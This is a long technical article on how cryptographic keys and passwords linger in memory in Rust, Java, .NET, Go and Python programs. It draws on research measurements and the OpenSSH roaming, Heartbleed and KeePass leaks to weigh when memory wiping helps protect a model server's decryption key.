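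A key can also be left unwiped because of how the program ends. When a Rust program "panics" on an unexpected error, by default it leaves its functions one by one and runs their destructors on the way. Many developers set `panic = "abort"` instead to make programs smaller, but a panic then stops the process at once without running destructors. The operating system may also write a core dump at that moment, which would save the unwiped key to disk. Calling `std::process::exit` skips the destructors too.

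An image of the whole machine can still expose an unwiped key after the process ends, although other programs cannot read the key. A server that must exit early can reduce this risk by explicitly dropping its keys first.

Rust's `Arc` lets several parts of a program share one value by counting references to it, and the value's destructor runs only when the last reference is dropped. If the model server keeps one reference in a cache for reloading the file, dropping all the others wipes nothing, and the key may stay in memory for the full 30 days. The zeroize crate declares a trait for such types, `TryZeroize`, whose method reports whether the wipe took place. The crate leaves the implementation to other libraries.

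### Proposals to change the language

Rust has no built-in type for secrets. In *Keeping Secrets in Rust*, arielb1 (2018) asked for a way to erase everything derived from a secret. arielb1 also noted that much of the work would have to happen in LLVM, which Rust's compiler shares with Clang, because LLVM has no concept of secrecy. The request was still open in May 2025.

A more concrete proposal by avadacatavra (2020) would have added secret integer types to stop secrets from leaking through the time a computation takes. It did not cover register spills or any wiping beyond a destructor. Rust's teams postponed it on 19 December 2020 to wait for support in LLVM, and one member offered to reopen it once that support arrived.

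Arcieri explained in that discussion that wiping was left out because a cryptographic routine creates many short-lived values, which later function calls often overwrite anyway. Wiping each one on drop repeats work and had caused real slowdowns for some users of zeroize. Nobody in either discussion gave a figure for the slowdown.

Arcieri preferred to wipe the stack once, after the whole algorithm has finished. His proposal, *Annotations for zeroing the stack of "sensitive" functions*, would let programmers mark functions that need this with `#[sensitive]`. GCC 14 later added a similar feature for C, called `strub`. Rust also lacks an option to clear registers when a function returns. *Toolchain security features status update* (Cook, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this option as available in GCC and Clang but still "needed" in Rust's compiler.

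Work on moves and destructors is further along, although it is meant to help asynchronous code and the Linux kernel. The Rust Project's *Immobile types and guaranteed destructors*, a goal accepted for 2026 and 2027, would let programmers define types whose values cannot be moved or cannot be forgotten. If the data key could not be moved, leak A and the call to `drop()` in benma's program would no longer compile. Leak B would still compile, because it copies the bytes without moving the value. A ban on forgetting would block `mem::forget` but could not make destructors run after an abort.

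The part on moves includes a trial implementation, but guaranteed destructors are still at the design stage. Types that cannot move also need a way to create a value directly at its final address. The Rust Project has a separate goal for this, *In-place initialization*, which runs until 2028, but has so far committed only to comparing the possible designs and recommending one.

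## Java, .NET and Go: secrets under a garbage collector

A Rust program can at least control where a key stays in memory. Programs in Java, .NET languages such as C#, and Go leave that to a runtime, which is code that manages memory for them. Its garbage collector finds objects that the program can no longer reach and reuses their space. This prevents many of the memory bugs common in C, but the program cannot control when an object is freed. In Java and .NET, the collector may also move an object to a new address while the program is using it.

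### How a collector leaves an old key behind

A moving collector copies live objects to new addresses so that the free space forms one continuous stretch. HotSpot, the standard Java virtual machine (JVM), creates objects in a region called Eden. At the next collection it copies those still in use to a survivor space, and later to a "tenured" region for long-lived objects. Suppose the model server were written in Java and held the data key in an array called `key`:

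| Step | Eden | Survivor space | `key` refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program unwraps the data key | 32 key bytes | Empty | Eden |
| 2. The collector runs | 32 key bytes | 32 key bytes | Survivor space |
| 3. The program fills `key` with zeros | **32 key bytes** | Zeros | Survivor space |

The wipe misses the copy in Eden because no variable refers to it any more. *Present but unreachable* (Pridgen, Garfinkel and Wallach, 2017) explains that HotSpot does not clear the old location after a move, to save time. The old copy stays there until new objects overwrite it, which may never happen. Each further move can leave another copy.

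If the collector doesn't run between steps 1 and 3, it leaves no copy. A password that the program checks and wipes within a millisecond is usually not copied. The data key is in use for two minutes while the server decrypts 16 GB, and if the server allocates new buffers as it works, the collector will almost certainly run in that time.

Java programs can also keep bytes outside the managed heap, in a direct buffer or, since Java 22, a memory segment. The collector does not move these bytes, and the program can overwrite them. But the standard way to create an AES key in Java requires an ordinary array, which puts a copy of the key on the managed heap.

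### Strings and character arrays

A program cannot wipe a Java `String`. Strings are immutable, so no method can change their characters after creation. Unrelated parts of a program can therefore share one string object, so overwriting a password could change text elsewhere. .NET strings and Python's `bytes` objects are immutable too. The program can only drop its references and wait for the collector.

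Include Security's *Immutable Strings in Java* (2025) measured how long Java 24 took to collect unreferenced strings on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Four threads each created a string, dropped the reference to it, and then allocated a block of memory once a second. The collector collected the strings after 12 to 358 seconds, depending on the block size.

These times depend heavily on how fast the test allocated memory. HotSpot normally collects when it runs short of room for new objects, and with the published block size of 62,500 bytes, the four threads together allocated only about 250 KB per second. A busy server would collect much sooner, and an idle one might wait for hours. The times are also lower limits on how long the secret stayed in memory, because the test stopped timing when the collector discarded the string, not when something overwrote its bytes.

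In a security review described in the Include Security article, a memory dump from an Android virtual-reality product contained user credentials that the software had stored as strings. When one Android app sends a password to another, the text may exist in the sender's heap, a shared buffer and the receiver's heap at the same time.

Java's own password functions, such as `Console.readPassword()`, return a character array instead of a string, so the program can overwrite it. An array is also less likely to end up in a log, since joining one to a message prints a type name and a number instead of the characters. But the collector can move the array before the program wipes it, leaving the old copy behind, and many libraries accept only a string, so the program has to create one anyway. Sometimes a copy exists before the program receives the array. Lee, Chen and Wallach analysed the Android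 framework and popular apps, and found passwords still in memory in several places, including the input fields where users had typed them.

### Counting TLS keys in Java's memory

Pridgen and colleagues measured how many keys a Java program leaves behind. Their Java client opened thousands of connections to a web server over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, with up to 192 open at a time. They modified the server to record every session's secrets. At the end, they imaged the client's whole virtual machine and searched the image for each recorded secret.

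With SerialGC, HotSpot's simplest collector, and a client that filled up to 80% of its heap, they recovered the keys of this many sessions:

| Heap size | Sessions | Client using plain sockets | Client using Apache's HTTP library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MiB | 5,000 | 489 (9%) | 286 (5%) |
| 1 GiB | 5,000 | 1,059 (21%) | 499 (9%) |
| 4 GiB | 10,000 | 3,177 (31%) | 1,608 (16%) |
| 16 GiB | 30,000 | 9,058 (30%) | 5,354 (17%) |

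A larger heap lets the collector run less often, so old keys stay in memory longer. The number of sessions also rose with heap size, so the percentages are the fairer comparison. For the socket client, they stop rising at 4 GiB. Keys were also easy to extract with G1, which collects the heap in small regions and has been HotSpot's default on servers since Java 9.

For each recovered session, the image typically held three or four complete copies of the session keys, plus one or two of the secret that both sides derive them from. Some of these copies came from Java's TLS code, which cloned arrays and discarded them without wiping them. The experiment does not separate those from the copies left behind when the garbage collector moved objects.

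Pridgen and colleagues then modified HotSpot to write zeros over dead objects, over the old location of each object it moved, and over unused heap space after each collection. Some secrets had reached memory that the JVM manages outside the heap, so they cleared that on release as well. In a second version, they also added wipes to Java's cryptographic libraries. They tested both with a 4 GiB heap and forced a collection before taking each image:

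| Client | Sessions (average) | Keys recovered: original JVM | Modified JVM | Modified JVM and libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sockets | 11,900 | 1,202 | 371 | 387 |
| Apache, Oracle's TLS library | 16,600 | 3,052 | 944 | 1,010 |
| Apache, Bouncy Castle's TLS library | 16,800 | 1,671 | 406 | 375 |

The modified JVM removed 69% to 76% of the recoverable keys. Many of the rest were probably in the tenured region, which HotSpot collects less often. Clearing the heap completely took two forced collections with G1 and four with SerialGC. With the same HTTP code, Bouncy Castle left about half as many keys as Oracle's library because it makes fewer copies.

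The extra wipes in the libraries did not help. Pridgen and colleagues report a modest increase in leftover keys and say HotSpot's compiler may have deleted the wipes. They conclude that wiping by the application alone will never be adequate. Their measurements are too weak to support this, because the differences are within the variation between runs (371 ± 94 against 387 ± 56 for the socket client), and the test used the library wipes only with the modified JVM, so it cannot show what they achieve on a standard one. The conclusion still holds, because an application cannot reach the copies left behind when the garbage collector moves an object.

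With G1, the fix added 21% overhead to a stock-trading application and 200% to a text search program, the only two benchmarks for which the paper gives results. Pridgen and colleagues therefore suggested a separate heap region for data that the programmer has marked as sensitive, so that the JVM could wipe that data promptly without wiping everything else.

HotSpot has since added the collectors ZGC and Shenandoah, which move objects while the program keeps running. They should create stale copies in the same way, but the 2017 figures are no guide to how many survive or for how long.

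### Java's `Destroyable` interface

Java's `Destroyable` interface, introduced in 2002, declares a `destroy()` method for wiping key objects. All secret and private keys have inherited this method since Java 8, but the default version wipes nothing and throws an exception.

In Java 21, a long-term support release, most programs store an AES key in a `SecretKeySpec` object. This class still inherits the default `destroy()` method, which throws a `DestroyFailedException` without wiping the key. The constructor also copies the array that the program gives it, so if the program wipes its own array, the object's copy of a 32-byte key stays in memory. Each call to `getEncoded()` returns another copy. If a developer catches the exception and ignores it, the code appears to destroy the key but leaves it in memory.

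Some standard classes do implement the method, including those for Kerberos keys and for the password that protects a key store. RSA private keys are harder to wipe because Java's usual classes store their numbers as `BigInteger` objects, which are immutable, like strings.

### Pinned arrays and `SecureString` in .NET

.NET's collector also moves objects, but a program can pin an array to fix it at its address. Pinning an existing array prevents only later moves, and an earlier collection may already have left a copy. Since .NET 5, a program can avoid this by creating the array pinned.

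The wipe function is `CryptographicOperations.ZeroMemory`. Microsoft compiles it with optimization and inlining turned off, so that the compiler cannot discard the write. In C#, the server's loading step would look like this:

```csharp
byte[] key = GC.AllocateArray<byte>(32, pinned: true);
try
{
    UnwrapKey(wrapped, key);
    DecryptWeights(model, key);
}
finally
{
    CryptographicOperations.ZeroMemory(key);
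}
```

The `finally` block clears the array even if decryption throws an exception. Pinning stops the garbage collector from moving that one array and leaving copies behind, and Java has no equivalent for arrays on its managed heap. Neither step clears registers, the stack or the key schedule inside the cipher object.

For passwords, .NET has an older class called `SecureString`. It keeps text outside the managed heap, can encrypt it in memory, and clears it when the program disposes of the object. Microsoft now advises against using it in new code. The encryption works only on Windows, so on Linux and macOS the text is readable in memory. Most functions also need an ordinary string or array, so the program has to make an unprotected copy before it can use the password. Where possible, Microsoft recommends authenticating with certificates or Windows accounts instead of passwords.

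### Why Go added a secret mode

Go's collector does not move heap objects, so a program can wipe a key on the heap in place. But when a goroutine, Go's lightweight version of a thread, outgrows its small initial stack, the runtime copies the contents to a larger one. According to the proposal discussion for Go's *runtime/secret*, the runtime did not clear the old stack.

The discussion began with another problem, in the Go version of the VPN protocol WireGuard. Go's cryptographic library keeps copies of keys in internal buffers that the caller cannot normally reach, such as the key schedule allocated when a program creates an AES cipher. WireGuard's developers had resorted to reflection, a way of inspecting an object's hidden fields, to find and clear these copies. Go's developers withdrew a documentation claim that one `Reset` method removed a key from memory, because nothing in Go could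 guarantee it.

The main argument for a new feature was forward secrecy. One participant described a WireGuard server that runs for a year before someone breaks into it. The protocol is designed to protect that year of recorded traffic, but it cannot if the temporary keys are still in memory.

Participants raised several objections:

- Reading another process's memory takes administrator rights, and an attacker who has those can replace the cryptographic library and capture everything. This is right about future traffic but not about keys erased before the break-in.
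- An early version of the idea would only have cleared marked objects when the collector freed them. A critic called this too weak to be useful because the collector might not run, and wanted either a proper solution or none. Supporters answered that a program in a hurry can start a collection itself.
- Go cannot stop the operating system from writing memory to disk, so careful key management needs specially allocated memory anyway.
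- A process that crashes while using a key can still write it to a core dump.

The last two objections describe limits that every wipe shares. The second still applies to the finished package, although only to its heap objects.

### What `secret.Do` does

Go (2026) introduced `runtime/secret` as an experiment in version 1.26, released in February. A program passes a function to `secret.Do`, and the runtime then cleans up after that function and everything it calls. Go's source code does this in five steps:

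1. It raises a counter on the current goroutine. While the counter is above zero, the goroutine is in secret mode.
2. It calls the function through a helper that catches any panic.
3. It erases the registers and the stack that the function used.
4. It lowers the counter again.
5. If there was a panic, it raises it again, as though `Do` itself had caused it. Error messages then do not name the secret function.

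For step 3, the runtime switches to a separate system stack and zeros the goroutine's stack from its far end up to the frame still in use. This needs no estimate of the function's stack use, unlike the zeroing array that nickm sketched for Tor. But Go clears the whole unused part even if the function touched little of it. A comment in the source code suggests recording the lowest point reached, as GCC's `strub` does.

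Other parts of the runtime check the counter too. According to the first implementation, Go's *runtime/secret* (2025), they handle secret mode as follows:

- **Stack growth.** After copying the stack to a larger block, the runtime clears the old one.
- **Heap objects.** The runtime attaches a record to every object that the function allocates, which tells the collector to fill the object with zeros when freeing it. Very small objects normally share a block and can keep one another alive, so in secret mode each gets its own.
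- **Calls to C code.** The runtime clears registers first, so that the C code cannot save leftover secrets to memory. It does not erase the system stack on which the C code runs, so a C cipher library has to clean up after itself.
- **Scheduling.** Go normally interrupts a long-running goroutine with a signal and saves its registers. It does not do this in secret mode, so a tight loop can hold up other work. The developers accepted this because cryptographic code rarely loops for long.

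The operating system can still interrupt the function with a signal and save its registers, which defeats Jasmin's stack clearing. Go handles signals on a separate stack. At the start of the next garbage collection, Go 1.26 sent a harmless signal to each affected thread to overwrite the saved registers, but did not confirm that the signal had arrived. Later source code zeroes the whole signal stack instead.

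### Limits and changes since Go 1.26

The package works only on Linux with 64-bit x86 or ARM processors. Elsewhere, `secret.Do` runs the function unprotected and gives no error. A program can detect this by calling `secret.Enabled()` inside the function.

Go's *secret* (2026), the current documentation, lists several gaps in the protection even on Linux. The protection does not cover global variables that the function writes. If the function calls `runtime.Goexit`, which ends the goroutine, cleanup waits until its callers' deferred functions have run. If the function panics, the panic value may refer to objects from inside the function, and these stay in memory at least as long as the value does.

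Addresses can also leak, because the collector stores pointers in its own buffers. *Go feature*, an explanation of the package for programmers, gives the example of a pointer to `table[b]`, where `b` is a secret byte. Anyone who finds that address and knows where the table starts can work out `b`. Constant-time cryptographic code, which avoids memory accesses that depend on secrets, normally has no such pointers.

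Go has twice changed how it handles goroutines started inside `secret.Do`. In the first implementation, starting one caused a panic. In the release candidate, code could start one, but it ran unprotected (Go, *secret*, 2025), and version 1.26 behaved the same way. A library that divided its work among goroutines could therefore leave key material in memory without warning. Since version 1.27, released in August, goroutines started in secret mode also run in secret mode (Go, 2026). The release notes list no other change to the package.

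The final 1.26 documentation also adds a warning, absent from the release candidate, that each marked object takes extra memory for its record and extra time to clear. If the function appends to a list or inserts into a map, the runtime has to erase each enlarged block, including the parts that aren't secret. The documentation recommends allocating memory in the caller beforehand and copying into it any result that should survive.

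The package was still experimental in August 2026. Developers have to set `GOEXPERIMENT=runtimesecret` at build time, and the interface may still change. The release notes for 1.26 and 1.27 do not mention any use of it in Go's own TLS library.

Go's tests plant a recognizable eight-byte value and then search freed heap objects, old stacks, registers and signal stacks for it. They would not find part of a key or a value computed from one. They also missed a serious bug. Morsing, in *[go] runtime*, wrote that wrapping an entire TLS handshake in `secret.Do` crashed the program almost immediately. When wiping an object, the runtime skipped the header but still used the full size, so it ran past the end and overwrote the neighbouring object's header. Knyszek (2025), in *[go] runtime*, submitted a fix on 17 December, about two months before the release.

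### The model server in Go

The model server could use the package like this:

```go
weights := make([]byte, size)
secret.Do(func() {
    key := unwrapKey(wrapped)
    decryptWeights(weights, key)
})
runtime.GC()
```

The main benefit of secret mode is that, if the cipher library is written in Go, the runtime marks the library's 240-byte key schedule for erasure without any change to the library's code. The program allocates the 16 GB weight buffer before entering secret mode, so the runtime does not mark it.

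When `secret.Do` returns, the key and its schedule may still be on the heap, so the server calls `runtime.GC()` to start a collection immediately. Without that call, Go would normally start one within about two minutes, even on an idle server. Neither sets a firm deadline for erasing them. Morsing, in *[go] runtime/secret*, notes that the collector can in principle take arbitrarily long to find that a value is unreachable. The server can erase the 32-byte key without waiting for the collector by overwriting `key` before the inner function returns, since Go will not have moved it on the heap. The program can't access the schedule, which has to wait for the collector.

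## How long secrets last in running systems, and leaks that exposed them

A password typed into a browser passes through the kernel's keyboard driver, the window system and several libraries before the browser's own code handles it. Each can keep a copy that the browser cannot wipe. Tests of a single program miss most of these copies, so researchers have also observed whole machines.

### Following a password through a machine

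Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, built TaintBochs, a simulated PC that stores a mark next to every byte of memory and every general-purpose register. It works as follows:

1. The researchers switch marking on while they type a password, so every keystroke enters the machine marked.
2. When an instruction copies marked data, the simulator marks the copy. When an instruction computes something from marked data, the simulator marks the whole result. It also marks any value that a program looks up in a table using marked data, because Linux translates keystrokes through such a table.
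3. After the session, the researchers list the bytes that are still marked and trace them to variables in the programs or the kernel.

A plain text search of memory would find much less, since the same password exists as keyboard codes, ordinary text and one-character strings. TaintBochs does not track data in the vector registers that AES instructions use, so it would be worse at tracing round keys.

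| Session | Where the password remained |
|---|---|
| Logging in to Yahoo Mail with the browser Mozilla | Mozilla's strings, the window system's event queue, and the kernel's terminal buffers, socket buffers and random number generator |
| Sending a web form to the server Apache, which passes it to a Perl script | The kernel's packet and pipe buffers, Apache's input and output buffers, Perl's file buffer and two Perl strings |
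| Typing an administrator's password in the editor Emacs | Two keystroke records, several strings, the stack and three kernel buffers |
| Logging in to Windows 2000 | At least two copies, not traced further for lack of source code |

One of the Emacs records holds the last 100 keystrokes, and an Emacs command displayed the password from it on screen. The other is a circular queue that overwrites a keystroke after about 4,096 further events.

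Small changes removed many of the copies. Chow and colleagues made Mozilla's string class clear its memory in the destructor, which halved the marked data in the browser. The rest came from code that had copied strings into plain character arrays. In Emacs, two added calls to `memset` cleared the queue and the discarded strings once the garbage collector had run. The experiments show where copies can remain, but each followed only one or two passwords through one session, which is too little to estimate how often copies remain.

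### From last use to overwriting

A year later the group measured time. Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005), in *Shredding Your Garbage*, recorded every read, write, allocation and release of heap memory in eight programs. They defined three lifetimes for a piece of data, all starting when the program first writes it:

- The **ideal lifetime** ends when the program last reads the data. No wipe could come earlier without breaking the program.
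- The **secure deallocation lifetime** ends when the program frees the memory, assuming that the allocator clears it at once.
- The **natural lifetime** ends when a later owner of the memory happens to overwrite the data.

The averages for six of the programs were:

| Program | Written | Freed | Later overwritten | Ideal | Secure deallocation | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 96 MB | 94 MB | 80 MB | 11 s | 21 s | 40 s |
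| Thunderbird (email) | 155 MB | 153 MB | 143 MB | 5 s | 10 s | 34 s |
| Python | 232 MB | 232 MB | 214 MB | 24 s | 23 s | 59 s |
| sshd (remote login server) | 6 MB | 6 MB | 6 MB | 0 s | 0 s | 5 s |
| ls (directory listing) | 23 MB | 22 MB | 20 MB | 1 s | 2 s | 65 s |
| xterm (terminal window) | 8 MB | 0 MB | 0 MB | 1 s | 1 s | 3 s |

Chow and colleagues report that clearing memory on free typically brings data lifetime to within 1.35 times the ideal, compared with 10 to 100 times without clearing. For Mozilla and Thunderbird, the ratio with clearing is higher, about 2, because graphical programs keep a page's data after drawing it in case the user scrolls or goes back.

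The natural lifetimes, on the other hand, are too low because they leave out data that was never overwritten. Mozilla freed 94 MB, and 14 MB of that was still in memory when the program ended. Some data also lasted much longer than the averages suggest. For sshd, the mean natural lifetime is 5 seconds but the standard deviation is 120 seconds, so some data must have stayed in memory for many minutes.

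When a program receives reused memory, it often doesn't overwrite all the old data. For example, it may reserve a 4,096-byte buffer for a file name and use only 30 bytes, leaving the old data in the rest. In a test, Apache allocated 57 MB but wrote to only 5 MB.

To see how long data lasts after a program ends, the group filled memory with numbered 20-byte stamps on three machines in daily use, released it, and searched all physical memory once a day. After 14 days, between 23 KB and 3 MB of stamps remained. The 23 KB was on a Linux server that had started with 64 MB, so about one stamp in 2,800 lasted two weeks there. After 28 days, that server still held 7 KB, mostly in gaps between the kernel's own objects. Restarting without cutting the power left most memory intact, and some laptops kept many stamps through 30 seconds without power.

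These machines had 1 GB of memory or less. A server with hundreds of gigabytes may reuse a released page much later, but it may also run far busier programs, so the 2005 times don't apply to it.

### Clearing memory on free

If programs free most data soon after its last use, the allocator can wipe it. Chow and colleagues tested this by modifying a C library, a compiler and the Linux kernel. Their kernel marked released pages that might hold secrets, and a background task cleared those pages within about five seconds. To reduce the amount of clearing, the kernel gave marked pages first to requests that would overwrite them completely.

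Linux has had its own version since 2019, in two boot options. According to the patch by Potapenko, in *mm*, `init_on_free=1` fills pages and kernel heap objects with zeros when the kernel releases them, and `init_on_alloc=1` does so when the kernel hands them out again. The measured costs of all these methods are:

| What is cleared | When | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Heap blocks (2005) | At every `free()` | Under 7% in nine programs |
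| Unused stack, plus kernel memory (2005) | Every 5 seconds | Under 2% |
| Stack frames (2005) | At every function return | Mostly 10% to 40% |
| Kernel memory (2005) | Pages within about 5 seconds | About 1% when compiling Linux |
| Kernel pages and objects, `init_on_free` | On release | 8.4% when compiling Linux; 3% to 5% in most cases |
| Kernel pages and objects, `init_on_alloc` | On the next allocation | None measurable when compiling Linux; under 1% in most cases |

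`init_on_alloc` and `init_on_free` both stop a program from receiving someone else's old data, but only `init_on_free` shortens the time that data stays in memory. `init_on_free` is slower because it writes to memory that has often left the processor's cache, while with `init_on_alloc` the next owner usually needs the memory in the cache anyway. This difference in speed is the main reason Linux has both. Kernel developer Michal Hocko had questioned the need for both during review of the patch, since clearing on free also protects memory that nobody has reused yet (message archived by Openwall, 2019). Both options are off unless the administrator or the distribution turns them on, and both skip a few kinds of kernel object that must keep their contents.

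`init_on_free` wipes only memory that goes back to the kernel, although its help text, which also appears in AlmaLinux's *Kernel hardening options*, describes anything freed as "wiped immediately". The C library normally keeps a freed key schedule's block for reuse inside the process, so the option may not wipe it until the process ends.

A clearing allocator inside the process closes this gap. One example is hardened_malloc, written for the Android-based system GrapheneOS. By default it zeroes small blocks on free and returns large ones to the kernel. Clearing by the allocator and clearing by the kernel therefore complement each other, as Chow and colleagues argued when they recommended clearing at every layer. They measured an overhead of under 7% for heap clearing, but on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, so the figure is only a rough guide to the overhead of such an allocator today.

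Neither the allocator nor the kernel can clear memory that the program has not released. A global variable stays in memory until the process ends. A circular queue like the one in Emacs keeps old entries in memory that is still allocated. A program with its own caching allocator requests one large region from the C library and hands out parts of it, so freeing a part does not return it to the library. xterm, for example, freed almost none of the 8 MB it wrote.

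### Three leaks, and whether a wipe would have helped

**OpenSSH, 2016.** The client in OpenSSH, the most widely used program for logging in to remote machines, had an undocumented feature called "roaming" for resuming a broken connection. Qualys' *Roaming through the OpenSSH client* (2016) explains how a malicious server could use this feature to steal the user's private key. The server set the size of the client's buffer for unsent data. The client allocated the buffer with `malloc()`, which does not clear memory, and the server then requested the whole buffer before the client had written anything to it.

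The server could therefore obtain only memory that the client had already freed. Qualys' researchers at first thought that the private key was safe, because OpenSSH wiped its key structures with proper wipe functions. In tests they nevertheless recovered keys, wholly or in part. On OpenBSD 5.4, two attempts together returned an entire 2048-bit RSA key. Qualys identified three causes:

1. The C library's file functions read the key file through buffers of their own and freed them unwiped. This was the most severe cause and affected BSD systems. On Linux, the C library returned these buffers to the kernel, which zeroed the pages before anyone reused them.
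2. Newer clients read the key file into a buffer that grew by `realloc()`. A default 2048-bit RSA key file is longer than 1,024 bytes, so the buffer had to grow again and could leave a 1,024-byte piece of the file behind.
3. OpenSSH cleared the buffer with `memset` or `bzero` just before freeing it, and an optimizing compiler could delete that call. Only version 6.6 used `explicit_bzero` here.

Qualys ranks the compiler's removal of the wipe as the least severe of the three causes, because the older versions of GCC kept the wipe, although people often cite this flaw as proof of what dead store elimination can do. Replacing every `memset` with `explicit_bzero` would have left the first two causes in place. An allocator that clears memory on free would have stopped all three, as would requesting the roaming buffer with `calloc()`, which returns zeroed memory.

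The Heartbleed bug, disclosed in 2014, let anyone on the internet read up to 64 KB of a vulnerable server's memory per request. It was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for many web servers. A "heartbeat" message asks the server to send back some data. An attacker could send a few bytes but declare a much greater length, and the server would also return whatever lay beyond those bytes in memory. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable.

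Heartbleed could expose a server's private key, although several experts first thought it couldn't. Errata Security (2014) reasoned that a server never frees its key, so a heartbeat buffer could never reuse that memory, but later retracted this as wrong. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) argued that the web server NGINX loads its key at startup, at a low address, while the bug reads only upwards from newer buffers. The company searched gigabytes of replies without finding a key, then set up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to steal its key. Someone succeeded after about nine hours. According to Sullivan, in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*, the first winner had sent at least 2.5 million requests and the second about 100,000.

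In *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, Rubin Xu, a Cambridge doctoral student who also solved the challenge, traced one way the key leaked. An RSA key is built from two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. Each prime in a 2048-bit key is 128 bytes long, so an attacker can test whether any run of 128 bytes in a reply divides N. Don Coppersmith's method can recover a prime from only half of it. To save computing time, Xu searched only for pieces of at least 77 bytes, and he found 242 in 10,000 replies.

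OpenSSL left those pieces behind. It wiped its temporary numbers after use, but when a number outgrew its buffer, the library freed the old buffer without wiping it. During each new connection, that old buffer still held a copy of p. A Rust `Vec` can leave copies behind in the same way as it grows.

Other participants, however, found complete primes. These could not be residue from freed memory, because the C library's bookkeeping overwrites the start of every freed block, as Matthew Arcus pointed out to Xu. They came from a copy that OpenSSL keeps permanently to speed up its arithmetic. Perfectly wiping freed memory would have removed Xu's 242 pieces, but attackers would still have obtained the key from that copy.

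Cloudflare explains that users' passwords and session cookies leaked from earlier requests, whose memory the server had freed but not cleared. Clearing memory when it was freed would have removed this data, leaving only the data of requests still in progress.

KeePass 2 is a password manager that runs on .NET. In 2023, vdohney found in *KeePass 2.X Master Password Dumper (CVE-2023-32784)* that KeePass's password box created a new string for every character typed. Typing "Password" left "•a", "••s", "•••s" and so on in memory, with a dot for each earlier character. A program that searches a memory image for these patterns can reassemble the master password except for its first character. The image can be a process dump, a swap file or a hibernation file, and the search works whether or not KeePass is locked. The strings can stay in RAM for a while after the program closes.

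A .NET program cannot overwrite a string, so a wipe function could not have helped. A garbage collector that clears memory would have removed the strings only once it ran. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-32784*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, KeePass 2.54 used different system functions, random decoy strings, or both. vdohney advises people who used older versions to delete old crash dumps, swap files and hibernation files from their disks, and to consider changing the password.

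| What leaked | State of the memory | Correct wipes in the program's own code | Allocator that clears on free |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH: private key | Freed | Help against one cause of three | Stops the leak |
| Heartbleed: complete primes | In use | No help | No help |
| Heartbleed: pieces of primes | Freed | Stop the leak, if OpenSSL wipes buffers that it outgrows | Stops the leak |
| Heartbleed: data of earlier requests | Freed | Would need a wipe in every buffer | Stops most of the leak |
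| KeePass: master password | Discarded strings | Impossible for strings | Not applicable; a clearing collector helps after it runs |

### Is wiping worth the trouble?

Sceptics say that anyone who can read a program's memory will find live secrets there anyway, or has easier ways to get them. Sophos' *Serious Security* (2023) argued that an attacker targeting KeePass would almost certainly need malware on the machine already, and could then record the keystrokes. Mendel Rosenblum, a TaintBochs researcher, conceded in *TaintBochs testing highlights the persistence of OS memory* that there are plenty of better ways to steal sensitive information. The patch that added `init_on_free` mentions arguments for and against the realism of the threat, and justifies the option partly on the grounds that some people want it however much it slows the system.

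The argument holds for malware, which can wait for the next password. It is weaker for memory disclosure bugs, which rarely let the attacker choose what to read. The OpenSSH flaw exposed only freed memory, so it could leak an unwiped copy of a key but not the live key. Heartbleed could expose the server's private key despite wiping, because the server needs that key for every new connection and therefore always has it in memory, but wiping would have helped protect the passwords of users who had logged in earlier.

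Defenders of wiping also argue that it protects secrets from someone who reads a memory image later, as the KeePass flaw illustrates. vdohney agrees with Sophos that the flaw adds little for malware already running, but calls it serious for anyone whose computer might undergo forensic analysis. Running malware can record a password as the user types it, but someone who later finds a hibernation file on a discarded disk can't.

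The forward secrecy argument for wiping memory is harder to test against these cases. Forward secrecy depends on erasing old session keys, but Xu searched the leaked memory for RSA values, not session keys, so we can't tell from his results whether old session keys were there too. The session keys that Pridgen and colleagues recovered from Java's memory are better evidence that unerased keys are a real danger.

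Case reports cannot show how much risk wiping removes overall, because when a wipe works, an attacker who reads the memory finds nothing and no one writes a report. They also don't show how many attacks succeeded. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four sites and found no use of Heartbleed before its disclosure, then attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards. This search was possible because the attack sends a recognizable message, which copying a swap file does not. For the OpenSSH flaw, Qualys suspected that sophisticated attackers had already used it, while the vulnerability record kept by GCVE (2016), updated in May 2026, lists exploitation as "none". Failing to find a leak is also weak evidence that there is none, as Cloudflare learned within nine hours.

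The incidents show that keeping a web server's private key out of the process that handles strangers' requests protects it better than wiping does, because the key is in constant use. Qualys notes that SSH keys held only by an authentication agent, a separate program that signs on the client's behalf, never leaked in any form. Cloudflare took a similar approach after Heartbleed, and its *Going Keyless Everywhere* describes a redesign over several years to protect private keys from the next bug of this kind.

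A model server has no reason to keep a live copy of its data key after loading the model, so a bug like Heartbleed could obtain the key only from remnants left in memory. The plaintext weights stay in use, like the web server's key.

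## Python and model loaders: counting the copies of a key and of decrypted weights

Most model servers run their loading code in CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Unlike Java, CPython does not move objects, so it leaves no stale copies at old addresses. It also counts the references to each object and normally frees the object as soon as the program drops the last reference. But a program usually holds a key in a `bytes` or `str` object, whose contents it cannot change, and CPython does not clear an object's memory when freeing it.

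### What remains after Python frees a key

CPython developer Pitrou confirmed in *Securely wiping cryptographic secrets in Python* (2013) that the interpreter does not wipe a block of memory after releasing it. For objects of up to 512 bytes, CPython normally uses its own allocator, which keeps freed blocks for reuse inside the process.

On a 64-bit system, a `bytes` object with a 32-byte key stores the key after a 32-byte header. When CPython frees the object, the allocator writes an 8-byte pointer over the start of the header and leaves the whole key intact. If a C program freed a bare 32-byte key, the GNU C Library's bookkeeping would overwrite half of it.

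The allocator tends to reuse recently freed blocks first, so a busy program may overwrite the key within microseconds. If the program creates no more objects of that size, the key can stay in memory for as long as the process runs. The kernel option `init_on_free` rarely helps, because CPython returns this memory to the kernel in regions of up to 1 MiB, and only when every block in a region is free.

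Setting `PYTHONMALLOC=debug` makes CPython fill freed blocks with a fixed byte, which overwrites any keys in them. The setting is meant for finding bugs and slows the program down. It doesn't overwrite memory that a C or Rust library allocates on its own.

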